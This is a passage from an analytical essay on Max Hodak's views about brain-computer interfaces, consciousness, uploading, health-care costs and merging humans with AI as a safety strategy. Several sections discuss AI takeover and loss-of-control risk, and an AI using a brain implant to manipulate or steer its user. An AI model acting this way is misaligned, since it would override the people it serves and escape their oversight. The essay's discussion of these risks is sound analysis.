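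Hodak told TechCrunch that to prove a theory of consciousness, "you have to see it for yourself", which would take a large brain-computer interface. He accepts that there may be no way to measure whether something else is conscious. If so, people can check only their own experience, and a researcher would have to make the thing being tested part of theirs.

*Mindmelding* shows how hard it is to say what such a test would prove. It imagines rerouting the signals in one person's optic nerves to another person's visual system. The second person would then see through the first person's eyes, but the experience would be the second person's own. The paper then imagines giving the second person access to the first person's experience by branching the fibres that leave the first person's temporal lobes and running them to the second person's prefrontal lobes, along with many of the links through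 the thalamus that binding may require. Even then, the second brain might only build a copy of that experience.

The problem is worse with machines. PRIMA puts an image into its wearer's experience, and nobody concludes that the chip is conscious. Similarly, someone who connected to an AI and felt their mind expand would learn that the AI could affect their experience, but not that it was conscious.

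First-person reports can also be wrong, especially when a brain's inputs or connections have changed. Split-brain patients sometimes make up a reason for what their left hand just did, and seem to believe it. Hodak told Y Combinator that in his own trial, researchers played a tone with each flash from a newly implanted PRIMA chip. When they then played the tone alone, patients said they saw the flash. The patients needed a few hours of practice to tell real flashes from imagined ones.

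Still, a BCI could do more than most current methods. Suppose a theory predicted that a person's visual field would suddenly widen when a connection reached a certain strength, and many people reported this at that strength without knowing the setting. Their reports would be real evidence for the theory and would not depend on trusting any one person, but they would not be the kind of proof Hodak has in mind.

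### Whether a copy would feel anything

If intelligence does not require consciousness, an AI could be far cleverer than any person and experience nothing. Hodak told Arena Magazine that nobody is sure how far language models are conscious, or "what their experience is like inside". The reporter who profiled him also describes a risk of uploading, which means running a copy of someone's mind on a computer. Uploading might keep or even improve the person's intelligence while ending their experience, and there would be no reliable way to notice. The wording is hers, but she credits Hodak with bringing up *Pantheon* to explain the risk.

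The neuroscientist Anil Seth, one of de Haan's co-authors, gives reasons to take this worry seriously, arguing that consciousness may depend on being alive. A computer program can be separated from the machine that runs it, but what brain cells compute is bound up with how they feed, repair and maintain themselves. Seth also thinks that the brain's most basic job is to predict and regulate the state of its own body, and that feelings arise from this process. On his view, a simulated brain might feel nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. He presents this as a serious possibility, not as proven.

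If Seth is right, Hodak's conscious machines could not be made of silicon alone, and an uploaded person would be gone. The biohybrid interface would be less of a problem, because its added neurons are alive. Replacing organs does not seem to be a problem either, since people with artificial hearts are still conscious. Both Seth and Hodak look for consciousness in a system that uses energy to keep something stable. Seth thinks the system keeps a living body stable, while Hodak thinks it keeps a representation stable, which a machine might do just as well.

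It is unclear whether Hodak wants to upload anyone. He predicted to TechCrunch that around 2035 the first patient will get to choose between dying of pancreatic cancer and being "inserted into the matrix". The reporter, not Hodak, calls this uploading. In the film, people in the Matrix still have their brains, and the machine supplies only what they sense. That would fit his plan to keep the brain and replace the rest, and it would avoid Seth's objection. But he also spoke to TechCrunch about "substrate independence", which suggests moving a mind to another material.

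### The society he pictures

Hodak expects the sick to be the first people to change. He said in *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* that within four or five years some patients may look back on a stroke or an injury as an "amazing opportunity", because the treatment gave them an ability other people lack. He expects more people to choose surgery as it becomes safer and as they age, and he told TechCrunch that the technology would be "really ubiquitous" by the late 2040s. When his interviewer in December asked whether this would create a class of people with superpowers, he said it was certainly possible, then talked about how serious the surgery is.

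He expects AI to spread more easily. He told Y Combinator that intelligence will become widely available "for those that have the agency to deploy it", and he is fairly optimistic about that. By agency he seems to mean knowing what you want and persisting, which is how he got into a laboratory that rarely took undergraduates. But how much people can act on what they want also depends on their money, health and free time, and he does not say what becomes of those who have little of these. Persistence may also matter less now that AI agents can work for long stretches on their own, though people would still have to decide what to ask for.

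Hodak thinks many humans might spend their time in simulated worlds. He told Arena Magazine that we are probably not living in a simulation now "but we should definitely build one". On Earth, space is short and people fight over resources, and the rest of the universe is too far away. Constructing a building takes years and a lot of money, but making one in a game engine takes hours. He also thinks the makers of virtual worlds could design them to favour defenders over attackers. Such worlds would still need chips and electricity, which are scarce, and someone outside would have to keep their inhabitants' brains alive. Whoever controlled the machines could also switch off any defence built inside the simulation.

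The scarcity that worries Hodak most is in health care. He says the price of phones and computers fell by almost 90% over twenty years and people now spend more than ten times as much on them, which he considers a great thing. Health care, he says, has a fixed bucket of money that grows very slowly, and every treatment that works adds to the demand on it. The United States already spends about 18% of its national income on health, so spending ten times as much would take more than the country earns. At his estimate of $200,000 per procedure, giving PRIMA to a million people would cost $200 billion. He told TechCrunch that the conflict between growing demand and limited money will eventually "break the healthcare system".

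His remark to Scientific American that technology makes things affordable is more hopeful. Implants could become cheaper as factories make more of them, as phones did. But each implant also needs an operating theatre, a surgeon and months of follow-up, and those costs will fall much more slowly unless machines take over that work too.

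## How dangerous he thinks AI is, and what he thinks would make it go well

In March 2026, Hodak told Y Combinator that his P(doom), his estimate of the chance that humans won't survive the arrival of superintelligent AI, is "not zero, but it's not 50%". He put it "well below that".

Both 1% and 30% would fit this description. If doom means the death of everyone alive, about 8 billion people, a 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths and a 30% chance to 2.4 billion. Hodak also did not say what he counts as doom. Someone who includes a permanent loss of control to machines, which might leave people alive, should give a higher number than someone who counts only extinction. He gave no date. His estimate may cover only the years up to 2035, the period he says he can see into. If it covers the whole future, most of that lies beyond 2035, and it is hard to tell what the estimate is based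 on.

Other people have given exact numbers, which vary widely. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 podcast episode, David Dalrymple, who directed a British government programme on AI safety, discusses why his P(doom) fell from 70% to 5%. In *Dr Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*, the podcast host Liron Shapira refers to an episode that gives the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes's P(doom) as 90%. Hodak's words are consistent with Dalrymple's 5% but not with Byrnes's 90%.

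He gave no reasons for his estimate. Just before it, he had voiced optimism about wide access to intelligence, which is a separate issue from whether AI stays under control. Wide access would keep one company or government from monopolizing intelligence, but it would also help people who want to do harm, and it wouldn't stop an AI from pursuing something nobody had asked for.

### Apes in glass boxes

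Hodak sounded more worried earlier in the same interview. He said that humans came to rule the Earth and now keep the apes most closely related to them "in glass boxes so they don't go extinct". He saw this as "a real history here of greater intelligence being very dangerous".

When asked what it was like to talk about connecting a computer to a human brain in Neuralink's early days, Hodak explained Musk's motive. By his account, Musk saw what was coming in AI earlier and much more clearly than many others, and concluded that AI could not be something separate from humanity. Musk wanted to know how AI could upgrade people rather than leave them behind. The remark about apes is Hodak's own, and he offered it to show that the fear is not "totally speculative". So he accepts that the danger is real, which is consistent with a P(doom) of, say, 10%. He does not say in that passage that merging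 with AI would remove the danger.

The comparison shows that a more intelligent species can do great harm without meaning to. Far more chimpanzees live in forests than in zoos, and people threaten those in forests mainly by hunting them, spreading disease and clearing land. The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy makes the same point with ants in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*. He says that if ants asked us to become as simple as they are, we would tell them to go away, and that a superintelligence might treat us the same way.

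The comparison is weaker as a forecast, because apes had no part in designing humans. AI developers can at least try to choose what their models will want, and test a few before making more. Whether they will succeed is the alignment problem, and we can learn little about it from the history of apes.

### The argument for merging

Hodak puts health first among the purposes of BCIs, but he told Y Combinator that "there's something to" the idea of merging humans with machines. He never sets out the full argument, so this section fills in the steps between the motive he attributes to Musk and the claim that merging protects people.

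AI will become far more intelligent than humans, and that will leave humans at its mercy. A person closely connected to an AI would share its abilities instead of competing with it. The person's aims would still direct the pair, and those aims would be good enough to trust with so much power. The connection would be ready before AI on its own got out of control.

Hodak accepts the first steps of this argument, since he says that superintelligence is definitely coming and that greater intelligence has been dangerous. The later steps are harder to defend.

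### Who would steer whom

If a connection both reads from a brain and writes to it, the AI can influence the person too. *We have to Upgrade*, an essay from about 2023 on the forum LessWrong, argues for developing BCIs as a form of AI safety. A commenter replies that you should not let an AI you don't trust read and write your brain, and that an AI trying to help would understand you very well through speech. If so, the connection is dangerous with a hostile AI and adds little protection with a friendly one, and people would have to know which kind they had before they connected. Merging therefore needs alignment to work first, or at least a reliable test of it. A comment on *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the "Dr. Octopus" problem, after the Spider-Man villain whose mechanical arms are run by an AI that takes control of him.

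On the Moonshots Podcast in 2025, Hodak said that AI models got their goals from human prompts, so "it might be that the agency remains with the humans". In that case, people would decide what they want and the AI would work out how to provide it. But an AI agent that works alone for days has to set many smaller goals of its own.

On the same podcast he said that how you let someone into your head is a tricky question. He thought the first people to do it would probably be long-married couples in which one partner had a terminal disease. They would connect their brains for the last year of that person's life, and if their experience had become one, the death of one body might be like a stroke from which the joint mind recovers. Such a couple would have decades of experience by which to judge each other, which nobody has with an AI model.

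When TechCrunch asked about hacking, Hodak smiled and said he worried "a lot more about Twitter". He was more concerned about people being manipulated through their eyes than through an implant. That makes sense for today's motor implants, which only read brain activity. But the biohybrid interface is meant to write into the brain as well, and people can put down a phone more easily than they can ignore activity in their own cortex. The vitamin that would kill the engineered cells offers some protection, but someone being manipulated through the implant might no longer want to take it.

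Hodak also hopes to add pre-trained cortex to the brain, which raises the same difficulty. Arena Magazine reports that he wants it to improve the quality of decisions rather than their speed. Whoever trained the cortex would therefore shape how its owner makes decisions, and would need a way to check that the training had worked as intended.

### Whether enhanced people would have good aims

*Biological superintelligence* claims that enhanced human minds would avoid the alignment problem entirely if they came before AGI, because a mind that works like a human brain does not have to be taught human values. But human brains also have cruelty and the wish to dominate, as *We have to Upgrade* admits. It says that awful people would go on doing awful things "with way more leverage", and that people must therefore become wiser as well as more intelligent. It expresses hope for technology that treats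 trauma and reduces fear, but leaves open how this would work.

Implants can already change how people feel. Hodak told Arena Magazine about Sarah, a patient who had lived with depression for years before doctors in San Francisco gave her an experimental implant. Her mood improved the moment they switched it on. But a device that lifts someone's mood doesn't necessarily make them wiser or kinder, and it could also make them content with something they ought to resist.

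Hodak said on the Moonshots Podcast that people who merge would have "a huge advantage", and that societies need to think about this. He did not say what they should do. One answer, which McConaghy finds promising, is thousands or millions of superintelligent minds that keep one another in check, like the branches of the American government. This could only work if many people were enhanced at around the same time, because otherwise the first few to have the surgery would have nobody of equal ability to restrain them.

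### How much a connection could carry

Engineers measure the speed of a BCI in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. These are the figures Hodak gave Moonshots Podcast in 2025 and Y Combinator in 2026:

| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Electrodes inside a blood vessel (2025) | 0.5 |
| Electrodes in the cortex (2025) | 5 to 7 |
| Motor implants (2026) | 10 |
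| Typing | about 20 |
| Speech | about 40 |
| Motor control he hopes for within about a decade | 1,000 |

To get from 10 to 1,000 in ten years, the rate would have to double about every eighteen months. Adding electrodes has not been enough to do that. Hodak said the research implant BrainGate uses 100 electrodes and Neuralink's implant about 1,000, yet he put both at 5 to 7 bits per second. He expects far more from the biohybrid interface. By his account, a device with 100,000 electrodes could hold a million neurons, which would form a billion connections with the brain. But those connections would not necessarily carry a large amount of usable information, and nobody has measured how much such a device would carry in a person.

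A thousand bits per second would be excellent for a paralysed person controlling a whole body, but would do much less to help anyone keep up with a superintelligence. At that rate an hour of speech would take less than two and a half minutes to send, but the speaker would still need time to think what to say. Hodak told the Moonshots Podcast that people perceive and remember only about 10 bits per second, so he does not expect BCIs to let anyone convey thoughts faster. He hopes instead that they will get images out of the brain, or add skills, knowledge and memory that make the same 40 bits per second of speech more intelligent.

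This is a better reason for a high-bandwidth connection than faster messages, but the brain would still be slower than the machine. Jim Rutt, McConaghy's host, says a neuron fires at most about once a millisecond, and on average about once a second. The commenter who warned against giving an untrusted AI access to the brain expects enhanced people to "keep up" with AGI for at most a few weeks or months. AI research would keep improving the machine half of the pair while the human half stayed much the same, until the pair was basically an AI system. Hodak doesn't answer this objection in his interviews.

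### Who would get implants, and when

Hodak told Y Combinator that the first users of implanted BCIs will be very disabled, because they gain the most from even a basic device. He does not expect the benefit to outweigh the risk of surgery for healthy 30-year-olds any time soon. Some healthy people may use simpler devices earlier, and he imagines a "digital Ambien" or "digital Adderall" that uses ultrasound to help them sleep or concentrate. The best ultrasound devices still require a hole in the skull, though he thinks engineers will overcome that. He does not work on ultrasound devices himself, and they would not merge anyone with an AI.

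In December 2025, he told TechCrunch that he expected the biohybrid interface to reach patients in need in 2035 and to be widely used in the late 2040s. On the Moonshots Podcast that spring, he had said he hoped to put the first grafts into monkeys within months. Three weeks before the podcast, he would have guessed that the first human recipient was four or five years away, but a possible collaboration now made him expect it much sooner. He said the first human recipients would almost certainly be stroke patients.

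A year later, TechCrunch described a more cautious first step in *Max Hodak’s Science Corp. is preparing to place its first sensor* (April 2026). Murat Günel, who chairs neurosurgery at Yale, plans to lay the sensor, without any living neurons in it, on a patient's brain. The sensor has 520 recording electrodes in an area the size of a pea. He would use it only in people who already need major brain surgery, such as stroke patients whose surgeons have to remove a piece of skull to make room for swelling. Science Corporation does not plan to ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve these trials, because it argues that the device poses no significant risk. Hospital ethics boards would still have to agree. The Next Web's *Science Corp is preparing to place its first brain sensor* (2026) says trials could begin in 2027, but Günel told TechCrunch this would be "optimistic".

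The living neurons would come later, and the company has not given a date for them. For another of its projects, a gene therapy for the eye, Hodak estimates five to seven years of clinical work, if it succeeds at all. If the biohybrid interface took as long and first went into people in 2028, it would reach patients between 2033 and 2035. That would just meet his date, but only if no trial failed. The brain is also harder to work in than the eye, which the immune system largely leaves alone.

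Even if all of this goes to plan, merging would come late. Demis Hassabis expects AGI by about 2029. That is about six years before Hodak expects the first patients to have the interface as a regular treatment, and nearly twenty before he expects it to be common. AGI could arrive several years later than forecast and still come before the interface is common. So on Hodak's own dates, most people would not have an implant when superintelligence arrives, and he does not claim otherwise.

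### The case for hurrying

People who want to speed up BCIs know about this gap. *We have to Upgrade* estimates that upgrading humans would take about 15 years, but that humans would lose control of AI in about six. It concludes that people should try to change both numbers, with more researchers, more money and help from AI. A commenter adds that markets would pay for much of the work because BCIs can make a profit. *Biological superintelligence* expresses the hope that AI more capable than GPT-4 but short of AGI could speed up the science in time.

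On The Jim Rutt Show, McConaghy explains why he would rather speed up BCIs than slow down AI. He says a slowdown works only if everyone joins it, because a single defector could dominate the rest, and he does not believe the United States and China would both hold back. He adds that governments might use safety as an excuse for more surveillance and control. A slowdown would also only buy time, so people would still have to find a way to live with superintelligence. He calls his alternative "bci/acc", short for BCI accelerationism.

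One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* considers the same choice and reaches the opposite conclusion. The commenter began studying neuroscience to enhance human intelligence, then left after concluding that it might take 50 to 75 years. He or she thinks people need about twenty more years before they lose control of AI, and that delaying AI is an easier way to gain those years than speeding up neuroscience. Hodak's experience supports the second claim. Money and AI can speed up the design of an implant, but surgeons still have to wait for neurons to grow and then watch patients for months or years. AI that helps with BCI research can also help with AI research, which has no such wait.

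A narrower case for BCIs is more convincing. If enhancement mattered mainly because it helped people make good early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI, a few enhanced researchers might be enough, and nobody would have to wait for the late 2040s. But Hodak expects the first implants to go to people with strokes and severe disabilities, and few healthy researchers would have brain surgery for a device that did less than a keyboard. BCIs might also help without making anyone more intelligent. The commenter who doubted that enhanced people could keep up suggests that American and Chinese leaders could use them to prove they were telling the truth about an AGI treaty. That would require a device that reliably detects lies in someone with strong reasons to defeat it.

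### Alignment and AI policy

Hodak has said very little about how to make AI safe. In his interviews with Y Combinator, TechCrunch, Arena Magazine and Moonshots, and in the onstage interview of December 2025, he does not discuss how developers should train models to be safe, how people should oversee them, whether companies should pause, or what laws governments should pass. His interviewers hardly asked, so his silence doesn't mean he opposes these measures. His complaints about slow regulators concern medicines, medical devices and factories. They are compatible with wanting strict rules for companies building superintelligence, but he has not said whether he wants such rules.
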